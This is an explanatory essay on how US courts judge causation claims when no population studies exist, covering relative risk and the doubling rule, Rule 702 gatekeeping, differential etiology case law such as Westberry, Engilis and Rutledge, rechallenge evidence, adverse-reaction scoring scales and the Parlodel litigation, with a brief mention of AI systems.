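# Proving causation without population studies: clinical and mechanistic evidence in court, and its counterpart for AI systems

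## What courts ask for, and why population studies are often missing

When a person falls ill after taking a drug or breathing a chemical and sues the company that made it, a court has to decide whether the product caused the illness. Judges in the United States usually look to epidemiology, which studies how often disease occurs in groups of people, such as the exposed and the unexposed. But many products have never been studied this way, and some can't be. The plaintiff then has to rely on other evidence, such as a doctor's opinion, a record of symptoms that came and went with the exposure, a biological theory or a few similar cases, and the judge has to decide whether a jury may hear it.

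The cause of many injuries is easy to prove. A cyclist who breaks an arm in a fall needs no scientist to show that the fall caused the break. A patient with asbestosis also has little trouble identifying the cause, because only asbestos produces that disease. Causation is harder to prove for strokes, most cancers, diabetes and birth defects, because they occur in exposed and unexposed people alike and the diagnosis alone does not identify the cause.

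### General and specific causation

In American courts, the plaintiff has to prove both general causation, that an exposure can cause a given harm, and specific causation, that it caused this person's harm. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, illustrates the distinction with a patient, loosely based on real litigation, who developed type 2 diabetes after taking the cholesterol drug Lipitor on and off for several years. Scientists can investigate whether Lipitor can cause diabetes by giving it to diabetes-prone laboratory animals, or by comparing diabetes rates in people who take it and people who do not. It is harder to determine whether Lipitor caused this woman's diabetes, because she had other risk factors: her age, a high body-mass index, high blood pressure and a diabetic parent.

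Sanders and colleagues point out that researchers mostly study what a cause does across a group, and rarely try to establish which of several possible causes produced one patient's condition. So an expert who testifies about specific causation mostly has to argue from the same group data used for general causation.

The standard of proof in a civil case is the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, or a probability above 50%. Scientists often want stronger evidence than that before they call a relation causal. A plaintiff who meets the standard, even barely, collects full damages, and one who falls just short collects nothing. Most courts have resisted proposals to award damages in proportion to the probability instead.

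### What a population study measures

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the handbook on scientific evidence for US federal judges, describes two main designs for population studies. In a cohort study, researchers take a group of exposed people and a group of unexposed people and count how many in each develop the disease. In a case-control study, they take people who have the disease (the cases) and similar people who do not (the controls), and compare how many in each group had been exposed. In the late 1960s, for example, doctors in Boston saw an unusual number of young women with a vaginal cancer. Researchers compared these patients with women born in the same hospitals at the same time. The mothers of all but one of the patients had taken the drug DES (diethylstilbestrol), and none of the controls' mothers had.

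A cohort study gives the relative risk, which is the rate of a harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. If 40 of 100 exposed people and 20 of 200 unexposed people fall ill within a year, the rates are 0.4 and 0.1, and the relative risk is 4. A case-control study gives an odds ratio instead, because the researchers choose how many sick people to include and so cannot calculate the relative risk directly. The odds ratio is close to the relative risk when the disease is rare.

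From here some courts take a further step, one that lies outside epidemiology proper. Stay with the 100 exposed people. At the unexposed rate, 10 of them would have fallen ill anyway, so the exposure accounts for 30 of the 40 cases. If nothing distinguishes the plaintiff from the other 39, the probability that the exposure caused her illness is 30/40, or 75%. For any relative risk RR above 1, the probability is

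(RR − 1) / RR

This is 35% at a relative risk of 1.55 and exceeds 50% only when the relative risk exceeds 2, so these courts treat a more than doubled risk as meaning "more likely than not".

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a plaintiff only if several conditions hold. The association must be causal, not the product of chance or of some other difference between the groups. The plaintiff must resemble the people in the study in dose and other risks. The exposure must also not interact with another cause. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but together they multiply it by 50 or 60, so neither single figure gives the right probability for a smoker who worked with asbestos. The formula also fails if the exposure merely brings forward a disease that the person would have had later, because the relative risk then understates the probability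 that the exposure hastened it.

Facts about the individual can change the threshold too. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease in which genes account for half of the background cases. If an exposure raises the overall rate by half, a relative risk of 1.5, then out of every 150 cases among exposed people, 50 are genetic, 50 have other background causes and 50 come from the exposure. For a plaintiff who can rule out the genetic cause, the exposure and the other background causes are equally likely, so any relative risk above 1.5 makes it more likely than not that the exposure caused her disease.

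The doubling argument is therefore best read as a claim about an average plaintiff about whom nothing else is known. Courts disagree about how much weight to give it. Some require a relative risk above 2, while others accept a lower one when the plaintiff has additional evidence. In 2002, a federal court in New Jersey declined to treat the number as "a password to a finding of causation". The UK Supreme Court discussed a "doubles-the-risk" test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* without having to rule on it, and Laleng and Feeny (2021), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, conclude that the judges did not reject the test as a matter of law.

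Epidemiologists commonly judge whether an association is causal by using nine considerations that Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality (the cause comes first), biological gradient (more exposure, more disease), plausibility, coherence with existing knowledge, experiment, and analogy. Hill warned that none of the nine could settle the question. Expert witnesses have sometimes applied the list without a population study. Green and colleagues see some logic in that but say it is not accepted method, because the considerations are meant for interpreting an association that researchers have already found.

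### The judge as gatekeeper

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge decides whether expert testimony is reliable enough for the jury to hear. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) traces how the rule took its present form. For most of the twentieth century, many courts asked only whether scientists in the field generally accepted the expert's method. The Supreme Court changed the test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs blamed birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of existing epidemiology.

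The Court held that general acceptance is not the only test, and that judges must examine for themselves whether the expert's reasoning is reliable. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. No single answer is decisive. The plaintiffs lost again when the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, although the new test looked more generous than the old one, in part because their experts had done the research only for the litigation. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) the Supreme Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is an "analytical gap" between the expert's data and conclusion.

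Since 2000 the text of Rule 702 has incorporated these decisions. The witness must be qualified and must have knowledge that will help the jury. The opinion must rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Many judges had left it to the jury to weigh whether an expert's data were adequate and how the expert had applied a method. An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 was meant to correct this. The party offering the expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. The amendment also reworded the requirement of reliable application, to stop experts from claiming more than their method can support, but otherwise left the list much as it was.

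The judge applies the preponderance standard to the reliability of the testimony, and the jury applies it to the cause of the harm. If the plaintiff doesn't persuade the judge, the case may never reach a jury. In both *Daubert* and *Joiner*, the trial judge excluded the experts and then gave judgment to the defendant without a trial.

None of these requirements mentions epidemiology, and Green and colleagues report that most courts have declined to require it in every case. They cite *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi* (1999), in which an appeals court approved expert testimony on causation even though no population study supported it. But they also say that courts face much harder problems when epidemiological evidence is scarce.

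### Why nobody has done the study

Part of the reason is ethical. A randomized trial, which assigns the exposure by chance, is the best way to find out what an exposure does. Researchers can run one for a drug they expect to help people, and such trials sometimes reveal harms, as they did with the painkiller Vioxx and heart disease. But researchers cannot ethically give people a substance they suspect is toxic. To study a solvent or a pesticide, they have to observe people who were exposed to it at work or by accident, and try to account for the other ways those people differ from unexposed people.

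Population studies can also be missing because the disease or the exposure is rare. Several women claimed that Parlodel, a drug that suppresses lactation after childbirth, had given them strokes. Strokes are so uncommon in women of childbearing age that efforts to carry out a study failed. To detect a doubling of a disease that strikes 1 in 100 unexposed people, a cohort study needs about 3,100 people in each group, by a calculation that Green and colleagues cite. For a disease that strikes 1 in 100,000, it needs roughly three million in each group. A case-control study needs far fewer people, 177 in each group in the 1-in-100 example, so researchers favour it for rare diseases. But it helps only if enough of the patients had the exposure, which is unlikely when few people anywhere have had it.

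Some exposures are so rare that there is no group to study and no ethical way to create one. *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) concerned an overdose of a drug, and a patient who receives such a dose may be the only person, or one of very few, ever to have received it.

Studies may also be missing because the first plaintiffs sue before anyone has done them. Researchers could begin the DES study only because women had already fallen ill, and a patient who sued a few years earlier would have had no such study to cite. Research into the cause of one plaintiff's injury cannot start until the injury is discovered, and by then, according to the National Academies chapter, a lawsuit is already likely. It would be odd to fault an expert for not doing that work independently of litigation. For some diseases, the studies may never be done. In *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2017), an appeals court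 criticized a trial judge for giving so much weight to the experts' lack of published work, and noted that rare diseases do not prompt published studies.

### What a trial with no cases excludes

A defendant may answer that thousands of people took the drug in a trial and none of them suffered the harm. How much that proves is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the probability that any one user suffers the harm, and let n people take the drug, each independently of the others. One person escapes with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which a trial with no cases would be a 5% fluke:

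(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%.

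If a drug harms 1 user in 50,000, there is about a 94% chance that a trial of 3,000 people will have no cases, since (1 − 1/50,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.94. By the rule of three, the absence of cases excludes only rates above about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is fifty times the true rate. If five million people then take the drug, it will harm about 100 of them. The company would have had to enrol about 150,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case beforehand, and one case with no comparison group would not show that the drug was responsible. This arithmetic does not help the plaintiff prove causation, though, because a trial of a harmless drug would also have produced no cases.

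Population studies may also be missing for AI systems, a subject that the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) added to its guidance for judges. When someone claims that an AI system injured them, or a company claims that its system is safe, there may be no incident statistics, meaning counts of harms from AI systems and the amount of use in which they occurred. The question is then whether examining the system's internals can show that it caused a harm or will not cause one.

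## Differential diagnosis: eliminating the other causes

A plaintiff without a population study usually calls a doctor, who lists the possible causes of the illness, rules them out one at a time and testifies that the product is the most likely cause left. This method is called differential etiology, though many judges call it differential diagnosis. In a 1999 case over talcum powder, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict that rested mainly on this kind of testimony.

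### Talc in a window factory

James Westberry worked at a window and skylight plant in Greenwood, South Carolina. The plant bought rubber gaskets from Gislaved Gummi (GGAB), which coated them with talc because bare rubber was difficult to handle. In January 1994 Westberry became a gasket cutter, taking the gaskets out of their boxes and putting them into a cutting machine. Nobody had warned him about the talc, and he wore no protective gear. He already had a sinus condition, and it gave him no relief after he changed jobs. In July he spent four days in hospital with a severe infection. From September he had several operations, including one that obliterated his frontal sinuses. He sued GGAB for failing to warn him, and the jury found in his favour.

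Westberry's main witness on causation was David Isenhower, the doctor who had treated him. GGAB argued on appeal that Isenhower had no epidemiology, published studies, animal studies or laboratory data to support his opinion. It added that he had no tissue sample showing talc in Westberry's sinuses and no study showing that talc causes sinus disease at any dose. Judge Wilkins (1999), in *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi AB*, accepted that Isenhower had no scientific literature to support him on talc but upheld the verdict. The trial judge had not examined the reliability of the testimony, believing that only novel science required it. Wilkins called that a mistake, but did the analysis himself and reached the same result.

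Isenhower could rule talc in because GGAB had supplied a safety data sheet warning that inhaling the dust in high concentrations irritates mucous membranes, which line the sinuses. Westberry himself gave the evidence that he had inhaled high concentrations. He testified that the gaskets were black but came out of the box looking white or grey, that he worked in clouds of talc, and that it settled thickly enough on the floor to show footprints. At the end of each day he had to clean his work area with a blower, which stirred the talc up again. Isenhower had no measurement of the talc in the air. Wilkins replied that such measurements are seldom available even for industrial workers, and that evidence of substantial exposure was enough.

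Isenhower had also tried keeping Westberry off work. Westberry's sinuses improved while he was away and worsened when he went back. This is evidence against causes unrelated to the plant, but it does not distinguish talc from anything else in the plant's air, because staying home ended his exposure to all of it.

GGAB proposed two other causes, a cold Westberry caught in May 1994 and the waterskiing he did that summer. Isenhower explained on cross-examination why he blamed neither. Wilkins does not repeat the explanation, but the dates support it, since the trouble began shortly after Westberry changed jobs in January. The law did not require Isenhower to rule out every possible cause. If a defendant names another cause and the doctor gives a reason for rejecting it, the jury decides how good the reason is. If the doctor has no explanation, the judge may exclude the testimony.

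GGAB's lawyer also conceded in his opening statement to the jury that a lot of talc could cause "some kind of problem with mucous membranes", but said there hadn't been a lot. Its expert admitted on cross-examination that he would change his opinion about the cause if the air had been as Westberry described it. After that, the main question was how dusty the room had been, which a jury can decide without any science.

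If GGAB had denied that talc could harm the sinuses, Isenhower would have had only the off-work trial and one sentence from a safety sheet, which concerns irritation, not disease severe enough for surgery. Wilkins might still have let him testify. But the case is much better authority for using elimination to prove specific causation when the parties nearly agree on general causation than for using it to prove both.

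The holding is broader than these facts. Wilkins wrote that a reliable differential diagnosis is a valid foundation for an expert's opinion, and that most federal appeals courts agreed. He cited his own court's decision in *Benedi v. McNeil* (1995), which allowed a treating doctor to testify, without epidemiological data, that acetaminophen combined with alcohol had caused a patient's liver failure.

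### A method that doctors do not use

Sanders and colleagues divide the method into three steps, citing *Best v. Lowe's Home Centers* (2009), a decision of another appeals court. The doctor first confirms the diagnosis, because the later steps depend on it. The second step is ruling in, where the doctor lists possible causes and supports the suspected one with general evidence and logic. The third is ruling out, where the doctor uses the facts about this patient to exclude competing causes. If several causes remain, the doctor must judge which is most likely.

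Wilkins trusted the method partly because of its standing in medicine. He quoted an earlier court's view that doctors widely accept it and that it does not often lead them to wrong results. But *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025), a chapter of the current handbook for federal judges, calls differential etiology "a legal invention not used by physicians". Physicians instead use differential diagnosis in its medical sense, a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms.

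Diagnosis also has a different purpose in medicine than in court. A doctor who sees the symptoms of a stroke wants to know whether a burst aneurysm or a blood clot caused them, because the answer affects the treatment. The doctor weighs the benefits and harms of more tests, chooses a treatment while still somewhat uncertain, and may reconsider if the patient does not respond, all without having to meet a standard of proof. A court wants to know whether something outside the patient, such as a drug or a solvent, was responsible, and it needs a probability above 50% to find that it was.

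A wrong diagnosis often comes to light because the treatment fails. But a doctor who wrongly blames a pesticide for a cancer will probably never find out, since the treatment is usually the same whatever the cause. So even if doctors seldom misdiagnose illnesses, a judge learns little from that about their error rate in identifying causes. Sanders and colleagues say that skill in matching illnesses to symptoms does not carry over to matching causes to illnesses. Unlike most doctors who testify, Isenhower could remove the suspected cause and watch what happened.

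Elimination still works if the true cause is on the list and the doctor has good grounds for each exclusion. Most disputes in court are about one of these two conditions.

### Ruling in without a study

Each regional federal appeals court, called a circuit, binds the trial courts in its region, so the rules can differ by region. Westberry's case came from the Fourth Circuit. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, is stricter about the first part of the doctor's reasoning.

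In *McClain v. Metabolife International, Inc* (Judge Royal, 2005), four people had taken Metabolife 356, an herbal weight-loss product containing ephedrine and caffeine. Three had strokes and the fourth had a heart attack. Hashim Hakim, a neurologist, took their histories, examined them, ran some tests and concluded that he could rule out all the usual causes. A jury found for the plaintiffs, but the appeals court reversed, objecting that Hakim had assumed, without proving it, that Metabolife can cause strokes and heart attacks. Ruling out other causes shows that Metabolife was responsible only if it can cause these conditions, and provides no evidence that it can.

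Royal divided such lawsuits into two groups. In the first, doctors generally agree that the substance causes the disease, as they do about asbestos and asbestosis, and the judge can go straight to the questions about the plaintiff. In the second, doctors do not generally agree, and the expert must first prove general causation reliably. Without that proof, a differential diagnosis generally cannot support an opinion on causation.

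The plaintiffs' evidence on general causation was poor. James O'Donnell, their pharmacology expert, could not give a harmful dose. He said that any caffeine added to ephedrine was too much, although he conceded that the recommended dose contained about half the ephedrine that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed. He also did not know the background risk, which is how often people have strokes and heart attacks without taking the product. Both are common, so ruling out the usual causes in one patient still leaves many other possible causes. Hakim added that one plaintiff had strokes only when she took the product, but she had another attack two months after she stopped.

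Both judges quoted *Mitchell v. Gencorp* (1999), which requires a plaintiff to show what level of exposure is hazardous to people in general and what level the plaintiff had. Wilkins treated this information as useful when it exists. Royal did not insist on precise numbers either, but considered an expert's method suspect if the expert neglected dose without justification.

Even so, the results conflict less than the language. GGAB had admitted that enough talc irritates mucous membranes, so Westberry is close to Royal's first group. Metabolife made no similar admission about strokes. A plaintiff in Westberry's position would have had a much harder time in Alabama if the manufacturer had contested general causation.

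*Best v. Lowe's* is more lenient. The plaintiff claimed he lost his sense of smell after a pool chemical spilled on his face in a shop, and the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had excluded his doctor's testimony. Under *Best*, ruling in a cause is part of the doctor's own reasoning, and the doctor has to make the suspected cause plausible, which is less than Royal required. The injuries also differed. As Sanders and colleagues note, timing alone may be quite persuasive when the harm follows the exposure almost at once. It is far less persuasive for a stroke in someone who has been taking a supplement for months, because strokes are common. So part of the difference between the circuits may come from the cases that reached them.

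### Causes nobody has identified

Suppose that a disease has two known causes, A and B, and that A accounts for 35% of cases and B for 25%. The other 40% are idiopathic, meaning that nobody knows what caused them. The plaintiff blames A, and her doctor has established that she was never exposed to B. Her chance of being right depends on what the doctor does with the idiopathic cases:

| | Cases due to A | Cases due to B | Idiopathic cases | Probability that A was the cause |
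|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing excluded | 35 | 25 | 40 | 35/100 = 35% |
| B ruled out | 35 | 0 | 40 | 35/75 = 46.7% |
| Idiopathic cases ignored | 35 | 25 | 0 | 35/60 = 58.3% |
| B ruled out and idiopathic cases ignored | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35/35 = 100% |

After the doctor rules out B, the probability that A was the cause is 46.7%, which is short of the civil standard. If the doctor forgets the unknown causes, the same evidence seems to prove the case with certainty. Once the doctor has excluded every other known cause, A is more likely than not to be the cause only if it accounts for more cases than the unknown causes do.

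The table's percentages apply to the plaintiff only if they describe people who were exposed to A, as she was. If they describe all patients instead, her case may be stronger. Suppose that only 20% of the population was exposed to A and that the other causes produce the disease equally often in exposed and unexposed people. Out of 100 patients, the 35 whose disease came from A were all exposed. So were a fifth of the others, which adds 5 cases from B and 8 idiopathic ones. For an exposed patient who can rule out B, the probability that A caused the disease is 35/(35 + 8), or 81%, so the plaintiff wins easily even though the idiopathic share in the table is the same.

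To know which calculation applies, the doctor needs the relative risk, which comes from a population study. Elimination was supposed to make up for the missing study, but without at least a rough estimate of the relative risk, the doctor can't say whether the one remaining cause is more likely than an unknown one.

This is roughly what happened in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products*, in which a man blamed benzene for a rare form of acute myeloid leukemia. He won the argument about general causation on appeal in 2011, but two years later the trial judge excluded his expert on specific causation. Between 70 and 80% of cases of that leukemia are idiopathic, and ruling out smoking and obesity did little to show that his was not. The judge would have admitted the testimony if the expert had offered data on a harmful level of exposure, but the expert apparently argued that no level was safe.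 Sanders and colleagues add that studies of low-dose benzene tend to find relative risks well below 2.

A doctor can sometimes get round the problem by showing that the patient's disease resembles the kind the product causes. In *Perry v. Novartis* (2008), parents blamed an eczema cream for their child's lymphoma, which usually has no known cause. The cream belonged to a class of drugs that suppress the immune system, and doctors knew that transplant patients on such drugs sometimes develop lymphomas. The judge suggested comparing the child's illness with theirs. The transplant patients' lymphomas arose from B cells, a type of white blood cell, and appeared 4.2 years after the operation on average, and never before 1.7 years. The child's arose from T cells, a different type, less than seven months after the first use of the cream. If the cell type and timing had matched, the parents would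 have had a much stronger case without a new population study. For many diseases, though, doctors know of no such distinguishing features.

Some judges leave idiopathic (unknown) causes out. Sanders and colleagues think this may be reasonable when such causes make up a small share of cases, and concede that any cut-off is partly a matter of policy. The error would be modest if idiopathic causes accounted for 10% of cases, but at 75%, ignoring them amounts to assuming that the alleged exposure caused the illness.

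### How often these plaintiffs reach a jury

Although courts do not require epidemiology, Sanders and colleagues reviewed the decisions and found that judges rarely let plaintiffs go to trial without it. Court opinions leave out claims that settled or that lawyers declined to bring, but the finding is still a reason not to read too much into *Westberry*. Courts often say that the lack of a study isn't fatal and then exclude the expert because the other evidence is too weak.

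Many of these plaintiffs lose on general causation, before the doctor's elimination of other causes matters. When there are no human data, judges are most willing to hear an expert who relies on animal research, and few accept laboratory work on cells by itself. A plaintiff who gets past that point does better if, as in Westberry, the exposure was heavy, the injury followed soon after it, and there are no strong competing causes.

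Judges also disagree about whether to admit thin evidence. In 2014 three federal courts admitted testimony on specific causation in suits against the drug company Novartis, and a fourth, in Alabama, excluded it. Sanders and colleagues do not say how much evidence a judge should require, because they regard that as partly a question of policy. They object that judges who admit weak testimony often give no proper reason. In litigation over testosterone drugs, for example, a court held that experts did not have to put numbers on the risks from other causes. That may be fair when the numbers don't exist, but the ruling does not explain why the experts preferred one cause to the rest.

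### How closely a judge may check the reasoning

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the western United States, has moved towards asking experts to give that reason. In *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2017), it reversed a trial judge who had excluded the plaintiffs' experts in a case about a very rare lymphoma. Judge Christen (2025), in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, described those experts as doctors at or near the top of their field with long experience of the disease. There was little research on its causes, so they had to rely partly on what they had seen in practice, but they also used the existing studies. The *Wendell* court did not require them to eliminate every other possible cause, and their alleged inability to rule out an idiopathic origin did not disqualify them.

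*Wendell* also said that judges should apply Rule 702 to favour admission, and that justice favours leaving difficult issues to the jury. In 2019 the trial court overseeing the national litigation over Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, went further. It set aside the problem of idiopathic causes and wrote that judges should typically admit opinions on specific causation even if they are closer to art than to science.

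Peter Engilis, a plaintiff in the same litigation, sprayed Roundup several times a month at his homes in Florida from 1990 to 2015. In 2014 he was diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukemia, a form of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. His expert on specific causation was Andrew Schneider, an oncologist with 34 years in practice. Schneider listed the possible causes, relied on other experts to rule in Roundup, and ruled out obesity because Engilis was marked negative for it on a "fact sheet" about him.

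At the hearing, Monsanto's lawyer produced medical records showing that Engilis had a body-mass index of 32.9 in 2000 and 33 in 2014, both above the obesity threshold of 30. Schneider objected that the index ignores where the fat is, then admitted that he had never examined Engilis or seen a photograph of him and could not say whether he was obese. He then argued instead that obesity does not cause this kind of cancer. He said he had seen both fat and thin people get it, and the night before the hearing he had found an article on Google that apparently supported him. His written report cited no research on the question. The trial judge excluded his testimony, which left Engilis with no evidence of specific causation, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in August 2025.

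Christen faulted Schneider for ruling out obesity without adequate grounds, but did not decide whether Engilis was obese or whether obesity causes lymphoma. Clinical experience can provide such grounds, and may be indispensable for a rare disease, but it counts for less when the doctor has ignored a large literature. Christen also wrote that there is no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony, despite what earlier cases seem to suggest, and that the result would have been the same before or after the 2023 amendment to Rule 702.

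The decision has the odd effect that a careful expert may now prefer to claim less. Schneider's opinion failed because he claimed to have ruled out obesity and couldn't justify that claim. He might have done better to say that he could not rule it out but still thought Roundup a substantial cause, because the Ninth Circuit does not require doctors to rule out every other possible cause. There is some sense in this, since a jury can weigh an uncertainty that the doctor has admitted.

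A year later, in July 2026, another appeals court, the Second Circuit, reversed a trial judge for checking experts too closely. In *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*, families blamed acetaminophen taken in pregnancy for their children's autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The dispute was about general causation, and the experts had plenty of epidemiology, which they interpreted with Bradford Hill's considerations. The trial judge had excluded all five of the families' experts and given judgment to the defendants in about 550 cases. The appeals court restored three of the experts.

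The most important was Andrea Baccarelli, an epidemiologist. The trial judge had faulted him for relying on studies that recorded how many days women took the drug instead of the doses. The Second Circuit answered that researchers in the field do the same, because data on exact doses rarely exist. The judge had also objected that he analysed autism and ADHD together. The appeals court pointed out that FDA scientists and Johnson & Johnson, one of the defendants, had also reviewed the evidence on several such outcomes at once. It held that Baccarelli had followed an accepted method and explained his choices, and that the jury should decide whether to believe him.

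The court did uphold the exclusion of two experts. Stan Louie, a professor of clinical pharmacy, had testified that taking acetaminophen for at least 28 days doubles the risk. The studies he cited compared women who took none with women who took it for anywhere from about 28 days to a whole pregnancy. The doubling was an average over that second group, so it is weak evidence of the risk at 28 days. The other expert had gone through Bradford Hill's considerations without explaining how much weight he gave to each.

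On these facts, the Ninth and Second Circuits are closer than the outcomes suggest. Neither lets a judge exclude experts for reaching the wrong answer, and both require the judge to examine how the expert applied the method. Schneider would probably have failed in New York for much the same reason as Louie. Baccarelli, who discussed the studies that went against him, looks more like the experts the Ninth Circuit has accepted. The circuits differ mainly in emphasis. Christen was concerned about judges who leave their job to the jury, while the Second Circuit was concerned about a judge who had done the jury's job. It told trial judges to take a "hard look" at reliability without ruling on correctness, and admitted that this is difficult in practice.

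*Rutledge* may help an epidemiologist more than it helps a doctor who identifies a cause by eliminating others. The Second Circuit defended Baccarelli by comparing his work with what other scientists do outside court. If Wong and colleagues are right that physicians don't use differential etiology, a judge has no ordinary practice to compare it with and must examine the doctor's reasons for excluding each cause, as Christen did with obesity.

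## Stopping and restarting the exposure

Besides ruling out other causes, a doctor can sometimes test the suspected one directly. If a patient's rash fades when she stops taking a drug and returns when she takes it again, the drug is a much more likely cause than anything that stayed the same throughout. Doctors call stopping the drug dechallenge and restarting it rechallenge. Westberry's time off work and his return to the plant were a rough version of this test.

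### An experiment on one person

A rechallenge compares a patient with herself, so her genes and medical history are the same with and without the exposure, whereas the people compared in a population study may differ in more than their exposure. But other things can change over time. Many illnesses come and go on their own, and patients tend to stop a drug when they feel worst, which is when they are most likely to improve anyway.

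Stopping and restarting the exposure works as a test only when the harm recedes after the exposure stops and the patient's condition is otherwise fairly stable. The drug must have time to leave the body before the doctor restarts it. The doctor also has to measure the same outcome each time, preferably with a scan or a blood test, because a patient who expects to feel ill may well feel ill. A dummy pill guards against this if the patient can't tell which pill she is taking. The doctor should also repeat the cycle, because the harm may follow a single cycle by chance.

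Suppose that a patient's condition improves half the time and worsens half the time, whatever she takes. A harmless drug will then look guilty after one off-and-on cycle with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and after three cycles with probability (1/4)^3 = 1/64. Suppose also that a harmful drug always produces the pattern. A cycle that fits is then four times as likely if the drug is the cause as if it is not, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by four:

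odds after k cycles = prior odds × 4^k

If the odds are 1 to 10 beforehand, one cycle raises them to 4 to 10, a probability of 29%. Two cycles give 16 to 10, or 62%, and three give 64 to 10, or 86%. So it takes two cycles to meet the civil standard.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If a harmful drug produces the pattern in only half the cycles, each cycle that shows the pattern only doubles the odds, and three such cycles leave the probability at 44%. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, three perfect cycles raise the probability to only 6%. One restart can be enough if the outcome almost never happens without the exposure. If the chance of a coincidence is 1 in 100, a single recurrence turns odds of 1 to 10 into 10 to 1, or 91%. Repetition doesn't remove a bias that is present in every cycle, such as the patient's own expectations.

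Unlike elimination, a convincing rechallenge can also prove general causation, because it shows that the drug caused the harm in at least one patient. It is evidence of specific causation too if that patient is the plaintiff. A plaintiff who relies on a published report of someone else's rechallenge still has to show that the drug caused her own harm.

### Grading a single case

Drug companies and regulators have standard ways to judge such reports. The best-known is the questionnaire in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981), in which an answer of "don't know" scores 0.

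| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return on restarting? | +2 | −1 |
| Could another cause alone explain it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return on a dummy pill? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find toxic levels of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
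| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the patient react similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means the drug is a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The points are not likelihood ratios, so a court can't read "probable" as a probability above 50%. A return of symptoms on restarting adds 2 points whether the symptom is a common headache or one that almost never occurs by chance.

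The WHO-UMC system, used by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization (WHO), sorts cases into categories instead of scoring them with points. A case is "certain" if the timing is plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the event is a specific, objectively defined disorder. The response to stopping the drug must be plausible, and a rechallenge (restarting the drug) must be satisfactory if one is necessary. A "probable" case requires a reasonable response to stopping the drug but no rechallenge, and other explanations must be unlikely. If another disease or drug could equally explain the event, the case is only "possible". A case is "unlikely" if the timing makes a link improbable and there are other plausible explanations. Two further categories cover reports with too little information to judge.

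Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists assess 63 suspected reactions. Pairs of assessors agreed on 38 to 63% of cases when they used their own judgment and on 83 to 92% when they used the questionnaire. *Agreement of Expert Judgment in Causality Assessment of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Arimone, Bégaud and colleagues, 2005) found poor agreement among five experienced assessors who worked without a scale. Belhekar, Taur and Munshi (2014) applied both the Naranjo and the WHO-UMC methods to about 900 reports and found that the two often put the same case in different categories. Even perfect agreement would not show that the assessors were right, because a shared questionnaire can lead them all to the same mistake.

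### The Parlodel reports

Judges examined rechallenge evidence closely in the litigation over Parlodel, a drug used to suppress lactation. Its active ingredient, bromocriptine, is an ergot alkaloid, and some drugs in that family narrow blood vessels. Women who had strokes, seizures or heart attacks after taking Parlodel sued the manufacturer, Sandoz, which later became Novartis. In several of the stroke cases, their experts, the toxicologist Kenneth Kulig and the neurologist Denis Petro, argued that Parlodel narrows arteries, which can raise blood pressure and cause a stroke.

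The best rechallenge report came from France. Putnam (2000), in *Globetti v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals, Corp*, describes a 32-year-old woman who took bromocriptine after giving birth and had a heart attack on the ninth day. An angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries, showed a complete blockage of her right coronary artery, which supplies the heart. Her doctors stopped the drug, and a month later she agreed to take it again under controlled conditions. Two hours after a dose of 2.5 milligrams, an angiogram showed that a spasm had narrowed the same artery by 70%, although she had no chest pain and her electrocardiogram had not changed.

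This is much better evidence than a patient's own account of feeling worse, because the doctors could see the spasm and it was in the same artery. If such a spasm is very rare in a woman of that age, even a single restart is strong evidence. But a catheter in a coronary artery can itself provoke a spasm, so an angiogram after a dummy pill would have made the result more convincing.

*Rider v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals Corp* (Roney, 2002) seems to describe the same patient but begins earlier in her history. She had severe headaches and hallucinations while taking the drug. These disappeared when she stopped, and her coronary artery closed after she resumed. So the first restart produced a different harm from the earlier symptoms, and only the second restart repeated an outcome.

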